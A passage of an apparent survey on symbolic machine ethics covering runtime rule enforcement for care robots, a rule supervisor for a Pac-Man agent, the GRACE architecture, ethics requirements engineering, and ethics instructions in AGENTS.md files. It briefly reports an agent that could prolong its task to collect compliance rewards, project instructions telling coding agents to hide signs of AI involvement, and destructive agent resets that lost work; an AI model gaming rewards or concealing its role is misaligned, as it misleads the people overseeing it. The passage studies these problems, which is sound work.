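The researchers tested the system on 750 cases with random values for the conditions, after working out which duties the rules required in each. A small wheeled robot supplied the simulated conditions, and the enforcement software ran on a separate computer. The software returned the expected duties in all 750 cases. This is good evidence that the researchers translated the rules correctly, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the test could not show whether the rules themselves were right. For example, under the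 printed rule for starting a session, if the room is too warm and the patient values privacy, the robot asks whether the door may stay open "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Taken literally, this exception prevents the robot from ever making its first request. The intended wording was presumably "unless it has already asked".

Enforcement added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. That delay hardly matters in an exercise class, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about two metres in the average time. The server that ran the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of this, and passing messages and preparing requests took most of the rest. The server's time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. With artificial rule sets about the size of the driverless car's 39 rules, it was 15 milliseconds.

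The researchers also ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI. That prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it cannot enforce the minute's rest.

They list three ways a system can become impossible to correct: it has no rules, its rules are incomplete, or it does not carry out the duties it receives. The enforcer cannot distinguish the first two from good behaviour, because in each case no rule applies.

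### A supervisor for a game-playing agent

An earlier enforcer does filter proposed actions. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic to a program that had learned to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" lets the player eat the ghosts too, for extra points. The researchers added a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts.

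The program can only move in four directions or stop, so the supervisor also needs rules that connect these moves with eating ghosts. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and could enter the same cell. Before each move, the supervisor turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts, derives which moves the rules forbid, and removes those moves. The learned policy then picks the best remaining move.

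Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games with each of several rule sets. These results are for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Also avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
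| Also avoid the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan rule almost eliminated ghost-eating without meaningfully reducing wins, and the reasoner usually needed about a millisecond per move. Nearly all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor between two edible ghosts. Even stopping didn't help, because a ghost could move into Pac-Man's cell.

When no move complies, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it obeys minus the number it breaks, and passes the highest-scoring moves to the policy. This also lets it handle contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a rule Neufeld and colleagues added that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In one recorded case where Pac-Man was trapped, moving would have broken two rules and stopping only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. Counting works less well when rules differ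 in importance, because one grave violation scores better than two trivial ones.

The supervisor records the circumstances of each violation, which helps people improve the rules. In a "vegetarian" version that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man once ate that ghost when both entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost was not edible when the supervisor checked the move, but it became edible before the game processed the collision. The researchers added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from such places, but they do not consider this a general solution because people may not always find a workable rule that prevents such situations. They would prefer a supervisor that could plan ahead.

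The stricter rules in the table show another weakness. Pac-Man can win without eating power pellets, but it usually lost when the rules forbade eating them. The learned policy does not take the filter into account, so it keeps ranking first a move that the supervisor removes. If the next-ranked move is to stop, Pac-Man may stand still until a ghost catches it.

In another experiment, the rules allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had eaten one. Pac-Man broke the vegan rule 55 times in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 ghosts eaten under the plain version. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the program learned from the extra points and got into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. Their explanation is plausible, but a difference of 12 could easily be due to chance.

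The supervisor can also use other reasoners. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version that uses answer set programming.

### Training the rules into the agent

An agent that learned the rules during training would not keep choosing moves that a filter then removes. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor gives feedback during training and can stay in place afterwards. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses penalties instead of a filter. The agent loses points whenever a temporal logic description of a violation becomes true. Rewarding compliance would be riskier, because an agent also complies with a duty that does not currently apply, and could prolong its task to collect more rewards.

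They also found that ranking norms strictly can cause a problem in a game where some risk of breaking the most important norm always remains. The agent may ignore everything else to reduce that risk slightly. Their alternative lets a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a tiny loss on a major one.

As AIhub explains, when an agent is trained with penalties for violating norms, the policy with the best score may not commit the fewest violations, and the agent needs retraining when a norm changes. A filter can apply a new rule at the next move. It is hard to say how the two approaches compare overall. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work published before January 2024 and found that most researchers changed the reward or the policy, and that few teams shared test settings. Researchers generally compared their agents with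 ones that had no ethics.

### GRACE: telling the agent what it may do

GRACE, an architecture proposed by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, separates moral reasoning from the choice of an effective action. At each step, three modules act in turn:

- permitted types = Moral Module(observation)
- proposed action = Decision-Making Module(permitted types, observation)
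- final action = Guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The Moral Module uses reasons as defaults to derive which types of action are permissible, such as protecting a patient's privacy. The Decision-Making Module contains the learned agent, which looks for the most effective way to carry out a permitted type of action. The Guard checks the specific action the agent chooses and can reject it. Because the agent receives the permitted types before it chooses, it may avoid Pac-Man's problem of repeatedly trying a forbidden move. A Moral Advisor, such as a person or a committee, reviews what the system did and supplies corrections.

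Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary language-model therapist, though they do not recommend rushing to build one. It starts with two default rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The Moral Module classifies the patient's location as private, so the only type of action it permits is protecting that information. The agent cannot send help without revealing the location, so it does nothing, and the Guard approves the decision not to act.

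The Moral Advisor objects that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds this as a third default and ranks it above privacy, the only default that applied in the criticised case. Next time, the patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. Reporting the risk now conflicts with following the patient's wish. Nobody has ranked these two defaults, so the Moral Module permits either action and the learned agent chooses. If the agent decides to call for help, the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

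Jahn and colleagues see this as a good use of the agent's ability to estimate the real danger and how likely an intervention is to succeed. But the architecture is meant to contain the agent, and in this case it leaves the most serious decision to the agent. A hospital could require a human decision whenever the defaults leave a conflict unresolved. Sileno and Zurek describe a stricter approach, in which a conflict leaves no acceptable action until someone supplies a rule for which norm takes priority.

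The AI therapist has not been tested with real or simulated patients. Two proof-of-concept programs apply GRACE to reinforcement learning and to language models, and a full open-source version is under development. Jahn and colleagues still plan to measure how much the moral constraints slow the agent down or reduce its performance, how reliably it follows them, and whether the system can use advice from real people.

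### When the agent is a language model

Pac-Man has five possible actions, and the game supplies every position exactly. A language model can write any text, and an agent built on one may also be able to send emails, run programs or make calls. Before a symbolic rule can apply to any of this, something has to turn the text into symbols.

The therapist's third default applies only if the system classifies a message as showing a foreseeable risk. A message that announces a plan for self-harm is easy to classify. But if a patient writes only that nobody will have to worry about them after tonight, the classifier may miss the risk, and then the default won't apply. This is another case of the grounding problem, but the same fact can usually be expressed in far more ways in a message than in a camera image.

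Checking the output raises a similar problem. The Guard can compare a telephone number with a list, because a call has a definite form. But to tell whether a paragraph reveals the patient's location, it must recognise that "the pond where we fed the ducks" identifies the park. Jahn and colleagues accept that the Guard may need neural components to interpret what it observes, and that some of its checks can be "probabilistic at best".

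Even a perfect classifier would report only the categories it was given. When the therapist first did nothing, its rules had categories for private data and wishes but none for danger, so the Guard could not flag the inaction. Sileno and Zurek distinguish two defaults for actions that no norm mentions. Under a permissive default, the system may do anything the norms do not forbid, including harm that they do not mention. Under a restrictive default, it may do only what the norms explicitly permit or require. A restrictive default would suit an agent with a short list of tools, but it would block most of what makes a conversational model useful.

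A series of steps can also cause harm even when each step looks harmless on its own. An agent might look up a patient's address for a legitimate reason, include it in a summary, and then email the summary to a relative. GRACE's action types are meant to cover whole sequences of actions and their effects, so a designer could forbid the combination. Jahn and colleagues have not yet chosen a temporal logic for describing such sequences or settled how to build the Guard's checks from it automatically.

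### Preferences that emerge after deployment

Designers may not know what a particular user wants until the system is in use. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should treat ethical preferences as requirements that the system collects and revises while it runs. The paper adopts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between *hard ethics*, the limits set by law and safety, and *soft ethics*, the choices that remain within those limits.

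One example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must obey airspace rules, which are hard constraints, but how often it flies and how much detail it records are soft choices on which people may disagree. A conservation agency may want better data, while residents want more privacy, and frequent flights can disturb the wildlife the agency wants to protect. The right balance may also change with the season.

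At design time, engineers would write *meta-requirements*, which specify how the drone should learn people's preferences, detect conflicts and stay within the hard limits. The drone would then negotiate a compromise at run time. Existing programs for automated negotiation mostly deal with prices, which both sides can compare in the same currency. Privacy and undisturbed nesting have no common unit, and Autili and colleagues do not want to reduce them to a single score. They also point out that the procedure raises its own ethical questions, such as who takes part and who represents people who cannot.

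A negotiation might never settle. If residents complain after every flight and the agency complains after every cancellation, a drone that responds to the latest complaint will keep changing its plans. One that responds to the number of complaints will favour whoever complains most. Autili and colleagues list stability and manipulation among the problems to solve, and say they offer a research agenda rather than a concrete solution.

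People may disagree about the line between hard and soft ethics. In SLEEC@run.time, four computing academics reviewed the rehabilitation robot's rules, including one that forbids sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought the rule protected autonomy, while another thought it only reflected a legal requirement, and the paper adopted that view. In a system that negotiates, this classification could determine whether the rule is negotiable.

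### Changing rules without losing guarantees

SLEEC@run.time lets engineers upload new rules while a robot is working. But any earlier check for conflicts, or proof that the design obeys the rules, applies only to the old rules.

Suppose a user who often falls and gets up unaided asks for the ALMI care robot's ban on calling for help, now revised to one minute, to be extended to four minutes again. The request is reasonable, but granting it would restore the conflict with the smoke alarm rule. The robot could first rerun the conflict check, which is quick, and refuse to load rules that fail. The user would then have to wait until someone with authority over both rules found a compromise. Checking the design again could take longer, and might show that the robot cannot meet the new duty in time.

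Corrections from a Moral Advisor can also have unexpected effects. The therapist's new default, which puts reporting a foreseeable harm above privacy, was right for the suicidal patient the advisor had in mind, but it does not specify how serious the harm must be. If the system counts a sore knee as a foreseeable harm, the therapist could alert the emergency services about a patient who plans to run a marathon with one.

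Engineers also need to decide what happens to duties already under way when the rules change. At mealtimes, the rehabilitation robot has five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently, and must alert a nurse if it fails. If new rules without this deadline take effect after three minutes, the nurse may never get the alert. Engineers could avoid this by waiting to change the rules until the robot has no unfinished duties, but this would also delay an urgent correction.

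Designers can keep the guarantees by checking a range of settings before deployment and letting users choose only within that range. The ALMI robot's user could then pick any ban of up to a minute, for example, without a new check. This works for preferences the designers foresaw, but a user who wants a four-minute ban would still need a new rule.

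## What software engineers ask for and where the methods fall short

Even a small change to a care robot's rules can mean new negotiations, a new conflict check and a new design. Engineers already have procedures for managing changes to ordinary requirements. Since 2018 several groups have asked for ethical requirements to be managed the same way, which takes much more than a suitable logic for representing them.

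### Calls for ethics-aware design

Aydemir and Dalpiaz's roadmap describes *ethics-aware* software engineering, in which developers collect the ethical values of everyone involved, analyse them and reflect them in the specification. For each ethical issue, an analyst records whether it arises in the software or in how people make it, which value it involves, and whom it threatens. For example, an app that reveals its users' locations threatens their privacy, while a company's working practices may threaten diversity among its developers. Symbolic methods have dealt almost entirely with issues that arise in the software.

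Guizzardi and colleagues want analysts to use techniques that requirements engineers have developed over decades. Analysts would take the principles and professional codes that apply to a service and derive functional requirements, which concern what the system does, and quality requirements, which concern how well it does it.

In 2021 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical requirements. An organisation that follows it explores how people will use a planned system, asks stakeholders which values the system affects, ranks those values and turns them into requirements. It also keeps a register that links each requirement to the value behind it. The standard specifies a process, so a company can comply with it and still write every requirement in English. It gives no specific guidance on designing an algorithm that respects a value, and symbolic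 methods could help with that.

*A Reference Architecture for Ethical-aware Autonomous Systems* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that engineers can adapt to particular machines. The template's requirements come from research papers, guidelines and laws, and they cover people who take no active part in what the machine does. The evaluation used expert interviews and worked through scenarios, which can show whether experts find the template sensible, but not whether a team that uses it builds a better robot.

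Requirements engineering for AI was at an early stage when most of these proposals appeared. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) found only 43 relevant studies published between 2010 and mid-2021, 13 of which proposed an idea without any empirical investigation. It named ethics as one of the areas that needed more research.

### Eight criteria

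Aydemir and Dalpiaz's development cycle requires stakeholders who contribute, a language that can express what they mean, and a way to check the result. IEEE 7000 also calls for ranking conflicting values and recording where each requirement came from. Since norms change, engineers must also be able to maintain the rules. IEEE 7000 is meant for organisations of any size, so ordinary teams should be able to do all this. There should also be evidence from real deployments that it works.

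The table shows how well each main family of methods meets these criteria, based on the family's best published example. "Yes" means researchers have demonstrated that the method meets the criterion, and "Partly" means they have done so only in some cases or with important gaps.

| Criterion | Deontic logics | Exceptions and priorities | Causal models | Fuzzy rules | SLEEC tools | Design checking | Runtime enforcement |
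|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of stakeholder contribute | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| The language can express what they mean | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Engineers can trace a principle to the code | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A computer can check the rules in reasonable time | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
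| The method handles conflicts between values | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Engineers can maintain the rules as norms change | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ordinary teams can use it | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Evidence comes from real deployments | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### Reasons for the gaps

Stakeholders have had little part in most of this work. Researchers themselves usually chose the moral premises, the utilities and the properties to check. The Andersons' learning programs used ethicists' verdicts, and the fuzzy version of the curtain rule lets users rate their own clothes, though the developers set the numbers for distress. The SLEEC tools do better, because lawyers, doctors, philosophers and psychologists have used them to write rules. But many of these experts co-wrote the studies, and no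 patient took part when engineers negotiated the patient monitor's consent rule. *Exploring ethical values in software systems* (Alidoosti, Lago and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 85 articles on ethics in software engineering and found that researchers pay too little attention to indirect stakeholders. For a dressing robot, these would include a visitor whom the camera records.

Each family's language omits something that another family can express. Deontic logics can express duties that arise when other duties are broken, but most can't express deadlines. Theories of exceptions and priorities can weigh reasons, but they generally don't work out what an action will cause. Causal models do, but they are awkward for expressing time limits such as "within two minutes". Fuzzy rules allow a condition to be met by degrees, but the duty remains all or nothing. Temporal logic describes what a design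 does and needs additions to express what it ought to do. An enforcer has the same limits as its rule language.

The SLEEC language has deadlines and exceptions, but it can't express a rule that forbids a harm only when the harm is a means to an end. Its users keep finding other things they want to express. Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) add response delays and an "unless–until" clause, which suspends a rule temporarily. A care home could use the clause to pause meal reminders while a resident is asleep and resume them afterwards. These extensions make the language more useful, but every other SLEEC tool then has to support them.

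Tracing a requirement from principle to code is hard because different tools handle different steps. A formula in deontic logic or a fuzzy threshold doesn't record the discussion that produced it. Bench-Capon's arguments have values attached, but nothing connects them to a program. Causal programs such as HERA apply a moral principle directly and can output it as the reason for a verdict, but they don't record where the utilities came from. Silva Junior and colleagues record the law, principle and proxy behind each rule, and they want negotiators to record the reasons for every compromise. Their model goes from values to rules, while the tools that generate code start from a design, so an engineer has to connect the two by hand.

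Scandurra and colleagues remove one of the gaps. They translate SLEEC rules into an abstract state machine, check it for conflicts and redundancies, and can then run the same machine as part of the robot's software. This avoids the mistakes someone could make when rewriting the checked rules for the running system.

The difficulty of checking varies with the method. Propositional defeasible logic and the SLEEC checkers work quickly, and enforcers need only milliseconds because they check one moment at a time. Provers for higher-order logic cannot prove or disprove every statement, checking whole plans against moral principles can be intractable in the worst case, and model checkers run into state explosion. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* compares one rule with sensor readings but does not check a set of fuzzy rules for conflicts.

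People have to decide how to resolve conflicts between values. A method can at most find the conflict, show what is at stake and apply the decision consistently. Priority rules apply decisions well, so they get a "yes" even though someone has to supply the priorities. A causal program gives a verdict under each moral principle but cannot choose between principles. Deontic logics can tolerate a conflict or report it as a contradiction. Verified agents follow a ranking set by their designers. The SLEEC checkers find most conflicts but miss the transitive ones. Among the enforcers, the Pac-Man supervisor counts violations, and GRACE leaves unranked conflicts to the learned agent. The fuzzy method has a fixed rule for overriding privacy and only determines when it applies.

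Maintenance is easiest when a change stays local. In a defeasible logic, an engineer can add an exception without rewriting the old rule, but has to place it correctly in the ranking. Users can change their clothing ratings, and engineers using causal frameworks can change the theory of the good without describing the situation again. Model checkers can rerun old proofs on a new design. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) let engineers add and remove SLEEC rules while a firefighting drone is running, but proofs about the old rules do not carry over to the new ones. Researchers in deontic logic have hardly addressed maintenance.

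Most of these methods need a specialist in logic. The exception is the SLEEC language, in which people without technical training have written and repaired rules, though only with help. They also have to know which tool they are using, because different groups have translated the language into a process language, first-order logic and abstract state machines, and the first two translations differ on when a response without a deadline is due. An ordinary team could easily approve a rule under one interpretation and enforce it under another.

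### The five-stage SLEEC process

Calinescu and colleagues combine these tools in a process that comes closer to meeting the criteria than any single method. A team lists what the system can perceive and do, writes the rules, checks them for faults, builds them into the system and verifies the design. The team may have to return to an earlier stage at any point, and a failure it can't repair ends the project.

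They name tools or published procedures for writing the rules, checking them and verifying the design. They describe two measures for building the rules into the robot, but name no tool for it. Engineers organise the training data to include clear examples of compliance and violation, such as a fall after which the user agrees to a call and one after which the user refuses. They also add *guardrails*, enforcers separate from the learned components, so that a new consent protocol doesn't require retraining the whole robot.

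A requirement can easily change between stages, as the description of one guardrail shows. The ALMI robot's revised rule R3 bans an emergency call only if a responsive user does not assent. Calinescu and colleagues describe its guardrail as preventing the call unless the user assents or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. An engineer who built the guardrail from that description would again leave an unconscious user without help. The description may be only a loose summary, but a tool that generated the guardrail from the rule would prevent this mistake.

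Calinescu and colleagues list several problems their process does not solve. General principles give little guidance on particular machines. For example, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics includes respect for human dignity. Turning that into rules for a dressing robot takes a lot of work, and a team building a diagnostic system has to start again from the beginning. More sector-specific guidance and shared collections of requirements for similar products would help. Stakeholders may also interpret the same value differently, and there is no agreed method for negotiating a ranking or deciding when a rule set is complete enough.

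Several engineering problems remain. Engineers must connect "the user consents" with specific sensor readings and decisions in the code. Consent may need renewing after days or weeks, while a robot reads its sensors many times a second, so they must also decide how often to check it. Recognising subtle differences between situations can take more computing power than the robot has. Calinescu and colleagues suggest testing in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of the robot and its surroundings, but researchers still need a formal way to connect the simulation with the rules. They also lack a complete solution for user preferences that emerge only after deployment, since the robot would have to notice the new norm and adapt to it without losing its guarantees.

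The remaining problem is education. Lawyers and ethicists sometimes ask for things a robot cannot do, and engineers overlook distinctions that matter to the lawyers. Calinescu and colleagues want universities and professional societies to teach each group about the others' work. That would take years, so teams starting projects now have to work with the people they have.

### What the reviews found

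Several research groups have reviewed work on building ethics into AI. They asked different questions and selected papers differently, so their figures can't be combined, but they agree that there is little practical evidence.

In their 2025 survey of computational machine ethics, Zhong and colleagues found that nearly half of the papers on top-down methods, a group that includes most symbolic methods, had no evaluation of any kind. Often there was no complete program to test, so the paper worked through an example instead. Most papers on systems that learn from data did include an evaluation, partly because such systems can be scored against a dataset of human judgements. Zhong and colleagues chose papers to represent the field rather than cover all of it, so "nearly half" is a rough guide.

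The existing evaluations are usually small, and researchers tend to design the test cases themselves. In one experiment that Zhong and colleagues describe, two humanoid robots travelled to sometimes dangerous places, with one robot playing a human. The other robot successfully followed Asimov's laws. This is a reasonable first test of a program, but it reveals little about how the robot would treat an actual person who hesitates, changes direction or gives an unclear order. Other teams use different scenarios, so nobody can say whether one method works better than another. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* offers its care scenario and rules for others to use, which is a step towards a shared test.

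Flatås, Nordsteien and colleagues (2025), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, searched for empirical studies of systems meant to act morally without human intervention, and kept 59 of the 6,752 articles they identified. They describe the development of such systems as "largely experimental". Most of the studies turned a single moral principle, or one aspect of an ethical theory, into something a program could calculate. Flatås and colleagues call this a thin conception of ethics and suggest that it may reflect the dominance of computer scientists and the lack of sustained work with ethicists and social scientists. Their review covers only journal articles from 2016 to 2024. It probably missed a good deal of the symbolic work, because computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, including several of the main papers on SLEEC rules and causal models.

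Martins, Lana and Villela, in *Ethical Principles Application in the Development of AI Systems*, cast a wider net. They examined 102 studies, published from 2019 to May 2024, that offered developers some practical help with AI ethics, such as a checklist, a framework or an audit procedure. They then recorded the stages of development at which each one could help:

| Stage | Studies (of 102) |
|---|---|
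| Design | 99 |
| Obtaining training and test data | 86 |
| Building | 20 |
| Testing | 17 |
| Deployment | 12 |
| Monitoring | 66 |

Martins and colleagues classed 84 of the solutions as concepts or frameworks and 71 as procedures, with many counted as both. They classed none as code, which suggests that a developer who wants to put ethics into a program will find plenty of advice and very little software. However, their search could have missed relevant software. It required the phrase "software development" or "algorithm development" together with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and a paper on deontic logic or model checking can easily contain neither of the first two phrases. They also mention a solution that adds fairness tests to a model's build process, which another reviewer might well have counted as code.

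The figure of 12 for deployment counts the solutions that a developer could apply at that stage. The study did not examine how many anyone had used, so industrial adoption of symbolic ethics remains hard to measure. The published evidence consists of case studies, simulations and prototypes, such as the ALMI robot and the humanoid that helps patients exercise. Fuzzy methods are less developed. Assadi and Inverardi describe earlier fuzzy work as mostly conceptual or confined to assessing risk, and find no fully implemented and validated system that makes ethical decisions.

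The reviews and the symbolic literature also emphasise different values. In Martins and colleagues' sample, 61 studies addressed justice and 60 addressed explanation and accountability, but only 16 addressed autonomy. Researchers who work on symbolic rules often write about consent, refusal and requests, perhaps because they usually use care robots as examples. They write much less often about whether an algorithm treats groups of people fairly. A company that wanted to cover both autonomy and fairness would have to combine work from two communities that rarely use the same tools.

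### Values in plain language

Many programmers have started writing values into their projects without any of these methods. They put these values in the context files that AI coding agents read, which are often named AGENTS.md and mostly explain how to build and test the program. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (May 2026).

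That paper examines 25 projects and gives six examples of ethical instructions. One project tells the agent to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", which gives it almost nothing definite to do. Another tells the agent to test software for bias by submitting the same qualifications under names such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel and comparing the results. The second instruction is nearly a formal specification, because a program could run the test and report a difference.

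Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, extended this work to 40,079 files from 8,893 projects. Besides context files, they included instructions for particular tasks, definitions of helper agents, and settings. Two language models classified the text under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects:

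| Principle | Share of files | A typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Ask a person before deleting or publishing anything |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain the changes and report what failed |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of the code and logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid actions that nobody can undo |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the program's text easy to translate |
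| Contestability | 1.2% | Report judgement calls so that the user can overrule them |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer options without steering the user to one |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the work that falls on volunteers |

These figures depend on a broad definition of ethics. When the language models had only the definitions of the principles, at least one of them flagged about 13% of the files. Adding examples of borderline cases to the prompt tripled that share. The larger count agrees better with the researchers' own judgement, but it includes any instruction that fits a principle, even if the programmer wasn't thinking about ethics. For example, a programmer may have written "never commit a password" only to protect the company's servers.

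The instructions mostly protect people who work on the software. In the sample that Gao and colleagues read closely, 57% named developers, maintainers or members of the project's community, and 20% named society or users of the finished product. None of the 93 files sampled for fairness mentioned discrimination or bias. The bias test with John Smith and Lakshmi Patel shows that such instructions exist, but finding none in 93 files suggests that they appear in at most about 3% of files concerned with fairness.

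Some instructions oppose a value that others promote. Of the 15 sampled files that dealt with credit for AI-written work, six included instructions to remove signs of AI involvement. The format allows this, just as the SLEEC language would allow a rule that exposes the user.

Context files do well on the criteria that symbolic methods fail. Ordinary teams write them, real projects use them, English can express any requirement, and anyone can edit a sentence when a norm changes. But they are hard to check. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions, and no solver can find a conflict between two paragraphs of English, although another language model might notice one. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that a sentence in a context file records a team's intention but does not enforce it.

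Requirements can conflict in ordinary situations. Cheong and colleagues imagine an agent that is allowed to work in only one directory and finds a password written into a file outside it. The agent could fix the file, report it or leave it alone. If someone had written both the restriction and the duty to protect passwords as symbolic rules, a checker might have found the conflict in advance. With a context file, the team learns how the agent resolves the conflict when it happens.

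The two approaches can work together. Settings and *hooks*, small programs that run before or after an agent's actions, can block a command outright. One project's settings forbid a command that discards unsaved work, noting that "Destructive resets have caused work loss multiple times". These mechanisms make up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files, though Gao and colleagues may have undercounted them, since a hook can enforce a value without describing it. They suggest using hooks to back up written instructions, and Cheong and colleagues suggest automatic checks before anyone merges an agent's changes.

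Programmers writing a check face the same questions as with the curtain rule. One project limits an agent to ten pull requests (proposed changes for human review) per day so that reviewers can keep up. A programmer has to decide what counts as a day. If the limit resets at midnight, the agent could open ten requests at 11:55 p.m. and ten more at 12:05 a.m. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this and gives reviewers the protection they presumably wanted. Another project asks agents to treat people who report problems with care because they took time to do so. No programmer could turn that into a simple check, but a language model may follow it quite well.

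### The case for partial methods

A team may not need to meet all eight criteria. A hospital that wants to stop a robot from sharing medical data without consent can write one rule, test it and enforce it. It does not need a goal model of human dignity or a logic that solves Chisholm's paradox. Patients benefit from the rule even if the robot's other behaviour has no formal specification.

Most methods in current research are not specific to any domain. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that narrowing the scope may make the task easier. They think medicine has attracted more work than most fields because it already had an accepted set of principles. In other fields, ethicists and specialists would first have to agree on them.

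Driving is a domain with definite rules. Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses equations of motion to propose how driverless cars should behave in traffic. The equations describe distances and speeds, but nobody had formalised the rules themselves in a logic, so a program could not reason about them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) makes this possible for part of the proposal by translating it into dominance act utilitarianism, the logic of agency that ranks possible futures. The translation covers obligations and abilities that matter on the road, but not gratitude or dignity. Researchers translated a company's proposal, so the paper shows that industry rules can be formalised, but not that industry has adopted the method.

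The argument is strongest where the harm is easy to name, sensors can detect it reliably and stopping is safe. It is weaker for a robot that lives with people. Helping someone to dress is a narrow task, but the robot may still face events outside it, such as a violent former partner appearing in the garden. A narrow task also doesn't guarantee that engineers can check every rule. They tested the dressing robot's design against fewer than a third of the rules. A family told that "the robot has passed its ethical checks" may reasonably think the checks covered more than they did, so a partial method needs an equally clear statement of what it leaves out.

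### The case that the demands are unrealistic

Some of the criteria conflict. More contributors tend to produce more rules and so more conflicts between rules, a richer language is harder to check, and a notation precise enough for a solver is harder for a carer to read. Better tools can reduce these problems, but researchers should not expect one system to meet every criterion completely.

The demands may also exceed what engineers achieve with ordinary requirements. Ahmad and colleagues report that AI systems usually lack precise requirements of any kind, because developers choose data and train a model instead of writing a specification. If nobody can trace "recognise a fallen person" to a definite part of a neural network, it seems unfair to criticise symbolic methods for failing to trace "respect autonomy". Some moral requirements deserve extra effort because the consequences of failure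 are worse, but failing to recognise a fallen person can be just as serious.

A deeper objection is that some moral ideas may not be requirements at all. Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and found that ideas such as practical wisdom and human flourishing are hard to express as rules or test scores. For example, a wise carer knows when to stop following a procedure, but a rule to stop "when it is wise to do so" doesn't specify when that is. Autili and colleagues object to the assumption that engineers can settle the requirements before people use the system. They want preferences to be revised and negotiated at run time. On their view, a fixed and fully traceable set of rules could be accurate when written but later stop matching what people want.

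Engineers can accept much of this and treat the criteria as directions for improvement. A team can involve more of the people affected than it did last time, or trace its five most serious rules even if it can't trace all 50. It can also leave some judgements to people. Cheong and colleagues recommend that teams list the kinds of decision an agent must refer to a person, such as how long to keep personal data, and limit the size of the agent's proposals so that a reviewer can read them properly. Nobody has yet tested these recommendations with software teams, and following them takes time, which most teams hoped to save by using an agent.

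Whether the criteria are goals or conditions matters most when a project fails to meet them. Under Calinescu and colleagues' process, a failure at any stage stops deployment. If the standard is impossible to meet, a team that applies it strictly will never release anything, even a care robot that would have been better than no help. A team that treats every criterion as a direction for improvement can release almost anything and promise to improve it later. To avoid both outcomes, the stakeholders would have to decide before work begins which failures are serious enough to cancel the project.
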